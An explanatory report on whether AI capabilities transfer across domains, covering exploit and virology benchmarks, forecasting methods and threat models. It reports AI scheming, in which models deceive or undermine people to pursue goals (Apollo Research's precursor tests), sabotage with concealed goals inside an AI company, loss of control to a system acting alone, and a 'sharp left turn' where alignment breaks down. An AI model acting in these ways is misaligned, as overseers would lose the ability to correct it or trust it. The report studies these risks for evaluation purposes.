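| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
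|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing exploits (ExploitBench) | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 21.4 |
| Capture-the-flag (CTF-Archive) | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 39.3 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 41.7 |
| Science olympiad problems (FrontierScience) | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 74.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 91.4 |

Mythos Preview beat Claude Opus 4.8 by about 19 points both at developing exploits and at rewriting programs, but by only two to four points in science. Models were already close to full marks in science, so there was less room for a lead. Still, the scores fit an improvement centred on programming better than an equal improvement in every field. A science score can also be a poor predictor of security ability. GLM-5.2 came within two points of Mythos Preview on the science exam GPQA but scored little more than a third as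 high on ExploitBench.

Security is closely related to programming, so this is at best a case of near transfer. Carlini and colleagues observe that the improvements that made the model better at exploiting flaws also made it better at fixing them. Practice at fixing ordinary bugs is therefore somewhat relevant, even if it wasn't labelled security training. Anthropic did not describe a comparison model without that practice.

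The Chinese company Z.ai described a similar case in August 2026. In an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), it called its new model's security abilities "emergent" and attributed every gain over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model. That rules out new pretraining as the cause, but the further training could have included security tasks, so it's unclear whether the skill came from training on other subjects.

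### Uneven progress within security

Even within security, Mythos Preview was not clearly far ahead at everything. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks into a Cyber ECI, a security version of Epoch's general index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model develops exploits, and only one focuses explicitly on defence.

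Epoch AI could not tell how much Mythos Preview had improved at finding unknown flaws, which is a separate skill. In May 2026, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to companies that were checking their software, so extra searching could explain much of the rise. When the model examined curl, one of the most heavily checked programs, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A large improvement in one security skill therefore doesn't establish a large improvement in the most closely related skill, let alone in biology.

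How large the leap looks also depends on the unit of measurement. AISI tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Progress looks steadier when measured by the average number of steps completed, which was 16 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview.

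A modest general improvement can produce a sudden new ability on long tasks. Suppose an attack has 32 independent steps and failing at any of them ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will finish 3% of its attacks, and one that succeeds 97% of the time will finish 38%. On a test of single questions, the same improvement would raise the score by only seven percentage points. General gains could therefore increase capability sharply in a field that depends on long chains of actions and barely change scores in a field that evaluators test with short questions.

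AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The result shows that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but not whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### What a model's working reveals about other fields

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and several other institutions, provides a more systematic comparison, covering coding, cybersecurity, maths and science. Once the leading models all get nearly full marks on a benchmark, their scores no longer show which is best. But the transcripts, which record how each model reached its answers, might still differ.

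The researchers gave an AI judge two transcripts in which different models had correctly solved the same easy problem, and asked which came from the more capable model. To learn how the judge's preferences related to ability, they first tested it on models from the previous six months whose ability on harder problems they already knew. They then used its judgments of 16 newer models to estimate those models' ability on harder problems. For comparison, they also made estimates by assuming that each new model was as good as the average of the older ones.

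The researchers used verdicts on transcripts from one field to estimate ability in another. The table shows the average squared errors of these estimates, so lower is better.

| Ability estimated | Guessing the older models' average | Field's own transcripts | Coding or security transcripts | Maths or science transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | 0.35 (security) | 2.52 (maths), 1.59 (science) |
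| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | 0.33 (coding) | 1.16 (maths), 0.94 (science) |
| Maths | 1.32 | 0.42 | 0.08 to 0.31 | – |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.08 to 0.31 | – |

Coding and security transcripts predicted each other's field well, and they predicted maths and science about as well as those fields' own transcripts did. But maths and science transcripts did not predict coding or security significantly better than the simple guess. After taking square roots, security transcripts gave a typical error in estimating coding ability that was 40% as large as the simple guess's, compared with 86% for science transcripts and 109% for maths transcripts.

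The researchers did not test why the results were so lopsided. One reason may be that coding and security transcripts contain more evidence, because the model works through many steps with software tools and a judge can see whether it notices mistakes and changes its plan. Maths and science transcripts consist almost entirely of reasoning about a single question. But tool use can't be the whole explanation. Hiding tool use from the judge did not change the error in predicting coding ability from coding transcripts, while hiding the reasoning more than tripled that error.

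Maths transcripts also predicted maths itself poorly. For the models of early 2026, the error was 0.57, worse than the 0.41 from the simple guess. Correct answers to easy maths problems probably look much alike whichever model wrote them. If so, the judge failed to predict coding from maths because it could learn little from those answers, and the failure does not show that the two abilities have little in common.

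The lopsidedness may also be partly real. Success at a long programming task is evidence of both reasoning and persistence, whereas success on a maths question is evidence only of reasoning. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving models long maths tasks with tools and short questions about programming. If the long maths tasks predicted coding ability well, the format would matter more than the subject.

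Estimates of coding and security ability from maths and science transcripts had 68% to 118% of the simple guess's squared error, while estimates of maths and science ability from coding and security transcripts had less than half of it. Coding ability had risen the most since the previous half-year, so estimates of it had more room to be wrong. That does not explain the result, because each error is compared with the simple guess's error in the same fields.

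The simple guess is based on the assumption that new models are no better than old ones, so a judge that could recognise only general progress would beat it in every field. The successful predictions are therefore good evidence that models have improved in these four fields together, but weaker evidence that a judge can tell from transcripts which of two new models is better in an untested field.

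Such predictions can also fail when a new kind of model appears. In early 2025, judges greatly underestimated the maths ability of the first reasoning models, which had learned to work through problems at length before answering. The squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for the others released then. Judges may also respond to the wrong features. In one example, the judge preferred the stronger model's answer for its explicit derivation but missed a mistake in that derivation.

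### How far open-weight models trail

Another way to test generality is to compare how far a model trails the leading models in different fields. If one general ability determined performance in every field, a model six months behind overall would also be six months behind in security.

Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the Cyber ECI, scores as high as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. On the general index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Open-weight models therefore seem to be two or three months further behind in cybersecurity than in general capabilities.

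However, the general estimate comes from May 2026 and the security estimate from October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The general lag may have changed in between, as it had been only about three months in October 2025. The general figure is also an average over several months, while the security figure describes a single model.

CAISI's assessment of July 2026 avoids both problems and suggests the opposite. GLM-5.2, released that June, was about as capable overall as a model from six months earlier (December 2025), and about as capable in security as one from four months earlier (February 2026).

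The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement. CAISI's general measure includes an unpublished software benchmark on which GLM-5.2 did badly. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private benchmarks, so an evaluator who includes more private tests will tend to find a larger general lag. The two security estimates also concern different models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a range of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

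A lag of six or seven months also appears in skills that aren't dangerous. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test in which models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

All these estimates lie between four and seven months, so the general lag predicts the security lag to within two or three months. That is accurate enough for a government to conclude that an open-weight model will match today's best closed ones in security within months rather than years. The general lag is less useful for predicting the best closed models, since one release, Mythos Preview, was about seven months ahead of the trend.

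Danger also depends on whether a capable model refuses to help. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about security but never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing exploits. Even within one field, its response to one kind of request poorly predicted its response to another. In biology, CAISI measured how often and in how much detail models answered sensitive questions, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than the American models did, which is a sign of weaker safeguards rather than greater skill.

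The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a finding by the nonprofit SaferAI that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading closed models on both security and biology tasks. This would be useful evidence that the model lags by a similar amount in both fields, but "a few months" is too vague to show how similar the two lags are.

### Precursors that gave little warning

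A precursor evaluation tests a simpler ability that should appear before the dangerous one, so that developers have time to prepare. Predicting danger this way seems easier than predicting it from results in another field, because the evaluator chooses the simpler ability for its connection to the danger.

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) examined how well precursor tests had predicted scheming, in which a model deceives or undermines people to pursue a goal. Apollo Research had built two sets of these tests in May 2024. One required a model to reason about itself, for instance by noticing that a filter was altering its output. The other required it to keep track of what someone else knew, for instance by ordering party supplies without revealing a baby's sex to the parent. In December 2024 Apollo Research published direct tests of scheming,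 which gave a model a goal and let it discover that its developers or users wanted something else.

Apollo Research ran each of 22 models 100 times on every test. Precursor scores correlated at 0.82 with a general measure of capability, but scheming scores correlated at only 0.41, which was not statistically significant. If all 22 models had general scores, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.41 correlation runs from about 0 to 0.7. Precursor scores predicted scheming scores poorly. The relationship was strongest between the easy versions of the tests, while the hard versions were useless or misleading as predictors.

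A precursor test can still be useful when its scores correlate only weakly with scores on the dangerous task, as long as models reliably cross some threshold on it before they become dangerous. Suppose that four models score 20, 60, 80 and 90 on the precursor test and 0, 0, 70 and 10 on the dangerous task. The correlation is only 0.48, but no model that scores below 70 on the precursor can do any of the dangerous task. A developer who investigated every model above 70 would have one false alarm and miss no dangerous models.

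Apollo Research therefore tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each level of difficulty. Some pairs missed few models, but often only because their threshold for scheming was so high (0.85, for example) that almost no model could count as a miss. Apollo judged the miss rates unacceptable for high-stakes decisions.

The hard precursor tests often depended on one unexpected insight, that something might be changing the model's output. This almost never happens in ordinary use, so even very capable models scored zero. A test that is harder than the dangerous task can't give early warning of it. The scheming tests partly measured inclination as well as ability, so a model that could scheme but didn't would get the same score as one that couldn't.

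These results cast doubt on two particular sets of tests, but they don't prove that precursors can't work. A model's inclination should matter less in security or biology, where evaluators can instruct it to do its best. Apollo Research recommends testing the dangerous ability directly wherever possible. For the regulator, that would mean putting GPT-6.2 Astra in a simulated commodity market instead of testing its arithmetic or its knowledge of trading rules.

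### From virology questions to laboratory work

In biology, researchers can directly compare a model's test scores with its uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model's help than without it. A model can score well and still provide little uplift, because a person has to understand its advice and carry it out by hand.

By 2025, AI models had overtaken experts on written virology questions. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) presents 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and beat 94% of the experts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61% in SecureBio's tests.

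*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted five tasks that together resembled a virology workflow. One group had AI models, and the other relied on the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The most notable was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it.

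Only nine people finished the workflow, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate handicap and a large benefit. The trial rules out that mid-2025 models turned most novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

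On written and computer-based tasks, the benefit was much clearer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. But the models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

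High-scoring models therefore helped people produce answers, but much less clearly helped them make experiments work. A novice in the lab may not know which details to ask about, may misread what is happening in a dish, or may follow correct instructions clumsily. Someone with laboratory training would have fewer of these problems and might gain more from the same model, but a trial of novices can't measure how much.

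The laboratory trial is also out of date. GPT-5 came out near the end of it, and on Epoch AI's general index, GPT-6 Astra is about as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may be better at interpreting a photograph of a failed experiment or at asking a novice the right questions, and people have had another year to learn to use them. But o3 already scored twice as high as experts before the trial began, so the further rise to 61% does not by itself mean novices would now succeed.

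A trial that finds large uplift remains informative, because later models with the same safeguards are unlikely to help less. Evaluators have to repeat trials that find little uplift, because those results become weaker evidence with each new generation of models.

In security, by contrast, a model can often do the whole task itself. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Anthropic gives no comparison group or success rate. Still, a test score is likely to be closer to uplift in security than in biology, because security work doesn't require anyone to do anything by hand. A model could therefore be equally skilled in both fields but much more dangerous in security.

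Market manipulation is closer to security in this respect, because a model with a trading account could place orders itself. But no comparison in the table includes finance, so the regulator has no measured relationship to apply to GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Evidence from | Used to predict | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, reasoning and autonomy | Security | Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview (Carlini and colleagues) | Large gain in exploits, but no control model |
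| Developing exploits | Finding unknown flaws | Benchmarks and counts of reported flaws (Epoch AI) | Seven months ahead of trend in the first, unclear in the second |
| Coding and security | Each other | Transcripts from 16 models | Good prediction both ways |
| Coding and security | Maths and science | Transcripts from 16 models | About as good as the fields' own transcripts |
| Maths and science | Coding and security | Transcripts from 16 models | Not significantly better than a simple guess |
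| General capability | Security | Lag of open-weight models (Epoch AI, Barry) | 4 months in general, 6 to 7 in security, at different dates |
| General capability | Security | Lag of GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | About 6 months in general, 4 in security |
| Security | Virology and molecular biology | Separate tests of OpenAI's Astra models by AISI and SecureBio | High virology score, but no step change to match the one in security |
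| Self-reasoning and tracking what others know | Scheming | 22 models, 100 runs per test (Apollo Research) | Poor prediction |
| Models' scores on biology questions | Novices' answers with AI | Trial with written and computer-based tasks | About four times as accurate as with the internet alone |
| Models' scores on virology questions | Novices' laboratory work with AI | Randomised trial, 153 people | No significant uplift from models of mid-2025 |

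## Can performance in an untested domain be forecast?

The comparisons between fields so far all used scores from both fields. The regulator has no scores from commodity markets, so a forecast for GPT-6.2 Astra would have to combine what market tasks require with how the model has performed in other fields. Several research groups have built methods for this and tested them on new questions, with results ranging from good to no better than chance.

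### Matching abilities to demands

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", rates questions and models on the same scales. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides rubrics for 18 scales that run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and working out what other people think. Five cover branches of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. ADeLe also rates how hard the answer is to guess, which matters for multiple-choice questions.

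The method works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, rates every question on every scale.
2. The model under study answers the questions.
3. For each scale, the researchers fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as demand rises. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
4. To judge a new question, they have GPT-4o rate it and compare its demands with the model's abilities.

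Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because its ability on the second scale is only 2 and the question demands 4.

Hard questions often make several high demands at once, so it is difficult to tell which one caused a failure. Each point on a curve therefore includes only questions whose other demands are no higher than the one being measured. By this method, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

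These abilities come from one model's results alone, unlike factors or ECI scores, which depend on which other models are in the data. The ADeLe Team, in an essay promoting the method, points out that factor analysis can't detect an ability that every model has or every model lacks, because such an ability produces no differences between models. An ability that all current models lack could still matter a lot in a new domain.

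Zhou and colleagues applied ADeLe to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and to 15 models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample of questions. For their main forecasts, the researchers trained a separate program for each model to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly, rather than comparing abilities with demands directly.

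### How accurate the forecasts were

The usual measure of such forecasts is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the probability that the forecast gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong, with ties counting as half. A perfect forecast has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose a forecast gave a model a 90%, 70% and 40% chance of correctly answering three questions it got right, and a 60% and 20% chance on two it got wrong. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. In five of them, the right answer had the higher forecast chance, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

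The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Halving every percentage in the example would halve the expected score but leave the AUC at 0.83. Forecasting a model's score in a new domain therefore also requires good calibration, which means, for example, that the model succeeds on about 70% of the questions where the forecast was 70%.

ADeLe's average AUC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. Its average calibration error rose across these three settings from about one percentage point to two and then four. A language model trained to predict success from the questions' wording matched ADeLe on familiar tasks, but its predictions worsened more than ADeLe's on new ones.

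An AUC of 0.75 is useful, but it was measured on new benchmarks, which aren't necessarily new domains. At least three of the 20 benchmarks test reasoning about time, so the program could have learned from one and then forecast results on another. The program's accuracy also fell most for reasoning models, which now lead the field. The model o1 already answered 84% of the questions correctly, and one as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra would probably answer nearly all of them, so its results would reveal little about its limits.

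### Inferring skills from answers

Cognitive diagnosis models, which come from educational testing, infer a test taker's skills from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They start with a table called a Q-matrix, which lists the skills each question requires. Suppose one question requires algebra, another requires geometry and a third requires both. A pupil who gets only the first right is probably weak at geometry.

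Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, applied this idea to 41 language models and 35 mathematical skills. A language model filled in the Q-matrix, and experts checked a sample of its work. For each skill that a question needs, the method calculates

(ability − difficulty) × discrimination

where discrimination is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A neural network then combines the results into a chance of success. Its weights can't be negative, so greater skill never lowers the forecast. Nobody knows the difficulty of a new question in advance, so the method gives every new question the same difficulty and discrimination. Two new questions that need the same skills therefore get the same forecast.

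Zhang and colleagues estimated each model's skills from one mathematics benchmark and used them to forecast which questions it would answer correctly on another. They report an AUC of 0.77 to 0.86 in their summary, but the highest value in their detailed results is 0.81. The alternatives they tried were weak, with AUCs of about 0.5. One used a model's overall accuracy as the forecast for every question, and a forecast that never varies has an AUC of exactly 0.5.

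The method achieved similar accuracy in chemistry (0.77), computer science (0.78) and physics (0.79). However, the researchers drew up a new list of skills for each subject and estimated those skills from answers in that subject. They did not use mathematics results to forecast physics results.

In *SKILLEVAL*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried a larger version with 3,811 models and 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. A language model described the skills each question needed, and the researchers grouped more than 13,000 descriptions into 100 skills. Their system, SkillEval, also estimates a new question's difficulty from its wording. On new questions from the same five benchmarks, its AUC was 0.72. It forecast models' overall scores much better, with a correlation of 0.99 between predicted and actual scores.

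Arda and colleagues then trained SkillEval on three of the benchmarks and tested it on the other two, MuSR (reasoning) and IFEval (following precise instructions). The AUC fell to 0.469, slightly worse than chance.

| Method | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ADeLe (Zhou and colleagues) | New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| ADeLe | New tasks | 0.81 |
| ADeLe | New benchmarks | 0.75 |
| Cognitive diagnosis (Zhang and colleagues) | A different mathematics benchmark | 0.77 to 0.86 |
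| SkillEval (Arda and colleagues) | New questions from familiar benchmarks | 0.72 |
| SkillEval | Two new benchmarks | 0.47 |

Questions that vary widely in difficulty are easier to sort, so the AUCs of different methods aren't strictly comparable. The drop within SkillEval is more informative than the differences between methods.

One reason is that removing the two benchmarks left 15 of the 100 skills with no training questions, so SkillEval had no evidence about them. But only 23% of the IFEval questions involved any of those skills. Another possible reason is that SkillEval learned to judge difficulty from the wording of questions about mathematics, science and reasoning. What it learned may not apply to IFEval questions, such as a request for a post about a pilgrimage that is all in lower case and uses the word "story" at least twice.

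The researchers also used SkillEval to choose the most promising model for each question. On MuSR, whose skills overlap heavily with those in the training data, the chosen models were right 47.0% of the time, about the same as always using the model with the best training score (46.7%). On IFEval, the chosen models were right only 41% of the time, compared with 73% for the model with the best training score and 44% for models picked at random. A single general score was therefore a much better guide to choosing a model in this new domain than a detailed profile of 100 skills.

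### What the extra detail adds

A forecast of which questions a model will answer correctly can have a respectable AUC without containing any information about that model. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, so a forecaster who knows only how hard each question is can still rank them fairly well.

Arda and colleagues tested SkillEval on 200 models that were not used to train it. With an average profile for every model, its AUC was 0.68. Using thousands of answers from each model raised the AUC only to 0.69. The answers improved predictions of overall benchmark scores much more, cutting the typical error from 9.5 percentage points to 4.2. Much of SkillEval's AUC therefore reflects which questions are hard in general, and the same could be true of ADeLe's.

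The named skills may also add little predictive information beyond ordinary scores. SkillEval's estimate of a model's skill correlated with its accuracy on new questions that needed the skill, but the average correlation fell to 0.02 once the researchers controlled for the model's accuracy on each of 38 types of task.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether scores on common-sense benchmarks help predict performance on other tasks that should require common sense. They gave 23 open models four popular benchmarks, which ask questions such as what is likely to happen next in an everyday scene. They then compared the scores with results on eight other tasks, such as recognising sarcasm or keeping track of a character's false belief. After they adjusted for model size, model family and scores on unrelated benchmarks, no correlation was statistically significant.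 With only 23 models and so many adjustments, though, the study could easily have missed a real relationship.

A second analysis was more favourable. The researchers predicted each model family's results from those of the other five, with and without the commonsense scores. Adding the scores raised the share of variation explained from −28% to 48% for false beliefs, and from 4% to 45% for a task about physical events. A negative share means the predictions were worse than guessing the average. Gains on other tasks were smaller or depended on the scoring method, and predictions for sarcasm and speakers' emotions remained worse than guessing the average.

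Benchmark names were a poor guide to which tasks a score would predict. On average, benchmarks correlated more weakly with tasks from the same area, such as social reasoning, than with tasks from different areas. A regulator would still need evidence that a benchmark labelled "finance" predicted performance in trading.

### Averages and individual models

A study of maths problems in different languages shows which parts of performance are easy to forecast and which are not. In *MULTILINGUAL GSM-SYMBOLIC*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) translated 100 school maths problems into 15 languages and varied the names and numbers to produce 30,000 questions. The problems are essentially the same in every language, so scores can't differ between languages because one set of questions is harder than another.

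The researchers predicted success from a few facts about the model, such as its size, and a few about the language, mainly how much web text exists in it and how much its grammar differs from English grammar. These facts can account for both differences between languages and differences specific to one model in one language. For example, if models generally score 10 points lower in Marathi than in English but one model scores 40 points lower, 10 of those points are a difference between the languages and the other 30 are specific to that model in Marathi.

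Adding the facts about languages reduced the unexplained variation between languages by 92%, but reduced the variation specific to one model in one language by only 23%. Enevoldsen and colleagues also predicted the scores in each language from those in the others. They predicted the average score of all the models to within 3.2 percentage points, while the typical error for a single model was 6.0 points.

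An error of six points is small enough for many purposes, but a few forecasts were much further off. The method predicted that Apertus-70B, an open model, would score 75% in English, but it scored 23%. Models in the Apertus family scored about 21 points higher on average in other languages than in English, so weak mathematics can't be the main explanation. Answers in the wrong format were marked wrong, which may have contributed.

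Changing the language of a maths problem is also a small change compared with moving to a new domain, where weaknesses specific to one model could be much larger.

### A hidden weakness

The item response formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index can show the effect of such a weakness. Take a model with an ability (θ) of 1 and a domain with a difficulty (b) of 0 and a slope (a) of 1. The predicted success rate is

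1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 73%

Now suppose that the model has a weakness of 1.5 in this domain and nowhere else, perhaps because its training data contained little about it. Its actual success rate is

1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − 1.5))) = 38%

No test outside the domain can reveal this weakness, because it has no effect there. Thousands more questions from other domains would make the estimate of θ more precise, but the forecast would still be 35 points too high.

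A weakness of 1.5 is large but not absurd. In this example, a weakness of only about 0.3 would produce the six-point error typical of the multilingual study, while a weakness of 2.3 would produce the error for Apertus-70B.

These errors partly cancel out when averaged across models. Suppose a second model has the same general ability but is unusually strong in the domain, by 1.5. It will succeed 92% of the time, so the two models will average 65%. The forecast of 73% is only 8 points too high for their average, but it is 35 points too high for one model and 19 points too low for the other.

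This also limits the proposal in *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) that evaluators should stop trying to measure intelligence and instead measure a model's average success over a broad and representative range of tasks. That average would be a sound basis for predicting how well the model will do across similar tasks, but a regulator who cares about one domain needs to know how far the model departs from its average there.

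### A short test in the new domain

Even a short test in the domain can reveal a large weakness. With ten questions, a model that succeeds 73% of the time will get about seven right, and one that succeeds 38% of the time will get about four right. An evaluator who treats six or more correct answers as a sign that the model has no weakness will misjudge the stronger model about 10% of the time and the weaker one about 13% of the time. With 30 questions and a threshold of 17 correct answers, those error rates fall to about 2% and 3%.

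Real tests show similar benefits. In the multilingual study, results from ten of the 100 problems in a new language cut the typical error for a single model from 6.0 points to 4.2. With 20 answers from a new model, SkillEval reduced its typical error on a benchmark from 9.5 points to 6.1. It chose each question based on the previous answers, favouring questions it estimated the model had about an even chance of answering correctly. Random selection took about 100 questions to do as well. However, SkillEval had already learned about those benchmarks from other models, an advantage an evaluator would not have in a new domain.

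The questions also have to represent the work, so the regulator's short test would need to consist of trials in simulated markets, each with a surveillance team trying to catch the model. People who understand market manipulation would have to design the trials, and each would take much longer than an exam question.

ADeLe could help in choosing varied trials by showing, for example, which ones demand calculation and which demand a sense of what other traders believe. It is less suited to replacing the trials, because a single ADeLe scale covers knowledge of medicine, law, education, business, agriculture and engineering. A model that knew a lot about medicine and little about commodity trading could still get a high rating on that scale.

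## Which threat models need general-purpose capability, and what follows for them?

A wrong forecast about one domain matters more for some threats than for others. Someone who wants a model's help with one step of an attack mainly needs it to be good at that step. A system that tried to escape human control by itself would need many abilities at once, so one serious weakness might stop it.

### How much breadth each threat needs

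Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets thresholds for four threats. These differ in how much a model must do and how much people do for it. The table adds three more: help with a single step, attacks on computer networks, and loss of control to a system acting alone.

| Threat | What the model must do | What people supply |
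|---|---|---|
| One step of a biological attack | Solve a particular technical problem | Everything else, including the physical work |
| Attack on a computer network | Complete a long chain of related tasks | A target and computing power |
| Known chemical or biological weapon | Help people with basic technical training wherever they get stuck | Hands, premises, materials |
| New chemical or biological weapon | Replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
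| Automated AI research | Do, or dramatically speed up, the work of a large research team | Computers, data, existing models |
| Sabotage inside an AI company | Pursue a goal and conceal it | Access to sensitive systems |
| Loss of control to a system acting alone | Plan, persuade, acquire resources and adapt | Only what it can obtain from them |

Depth and breadth of capability are separate requirements. Designing a new weapon takes far more expertise than making a known one, but a well-funded team could get by with a model that was brilliant in one field and mediocre in the rest.

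How broad an AI's capabilities must be to pose a threat also depends on its circumstances, so loss of control could begin with a system that can't do everything. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage requires only a "moderate capacity" for acting independently and deceiving people, because the company has already given the system access and relies on its work. An AI outside the company would first need to find money and computers to do comparable damage.

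Market manipulation could require broad or narrow capability, depending on who is using the model. A dishonest trader already has capital, accounts and contacts, and might want GPT-6.2 Astra only to calculate how to move a price. A model acting alone would have to obtain all of those and keep the scheme hidden. The regulator needs a separate threat model for each case, because a weakness that would stop a model acting alone might not matter to the trader.

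### The probability of having every ability

Suppose a plan needs five abilities: planning, persuading people, making money, breaking into computers and adapting when something goes wrong. An assessor thinks a model has an 80% chance of having each one. If the abilities are independent, the chance that it has all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

If a single factor drives all five abilities, the model has either all five or none, and the chance that it has all five is 0.8. The table also gives an intermediate case, where the strength of each ability follows a bell curve, any two strengths have a correlation of 0.5, and an ability counts as present when its strength is above a fixed level.

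| Chance of each ability | All five, if independent | All five, with correlations of 0.5 | All five, with one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | – | 0.95 |

Whether a single factor determines a model's abilities or they are independent matters most when the model is not certain to have each one. If a threat requires five abilities and the model has a 0.5 probability of having each, it is 16 times as likely to have all five under a single factor as under independence. At a probability of 0.95, it is only about a quarter more likely. So if developers improve every ability separately, a model can become broadly capable without any transfer between abilities, and the need for breadth will provide less and less protection.

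The correlation between abilities also affects how an assessor should interpret test results. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having each of five abilities, and tests show that it has four of them. The chance that it has the fifth is still 50% if the abilities are independent, but rises to 83% if their correlations are 0.5, and to 100% if a single factor determines all five.

An assessor can't simply use the benchmark correlations between models in this calculation, because they partly reflect the difference between old and new models, and the assessor already knows that the model is new. The calculation depends on whether the remaining uncertainties are correlated. A model that is better than expected at planning may also be better than expected at adapting, but unexpectedly good planning is weaker evidence about whether it can make money.

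### The case for a single general ability

The right-hand column would be relevant if general intelligence were a single property that applied everywhere. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares predicted that some AI would eventually generalise so far beyond its training that it mastered fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He thought it would probably need no explicit training for its most skilled feats, and points out that people reached the Moon even though evolution never selected them for rocket engineering.

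Soares argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and that a system that learns them well enough can apply them to problems its developers never gave it. He calls the resulting jump a "sharp left turn" and thinks it could happen without the AI improving itself. He also expects the system's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend, to break down at that point. He reasons that accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal, but that there is no equally strong pressure for a system's goals to match human ones. A good record on familiar tasks would then be weak evidence of how the system will behave on new ones.

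Some researchers treat general intelligence as all or nothing. They compare it to Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory, which a computer either has or lacks. To found a new branch of mathematics, a system has to form new concepts and reason with them. On this view, any system that can do so can also form the concepts it needs for engineering or deception, so an AI capable of founding a new branch of mathematics would also be capable of scheming.

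The comparison with computers can also support the opposite conclusion. Some extremely simple systems are Turing complete, so the threshold for general intelligence might also be low, and AI might already have passed it without a dramatic jump. Playing chess and using language once seemed to require general intelligence, but engineers then built systems that could do one without the other.

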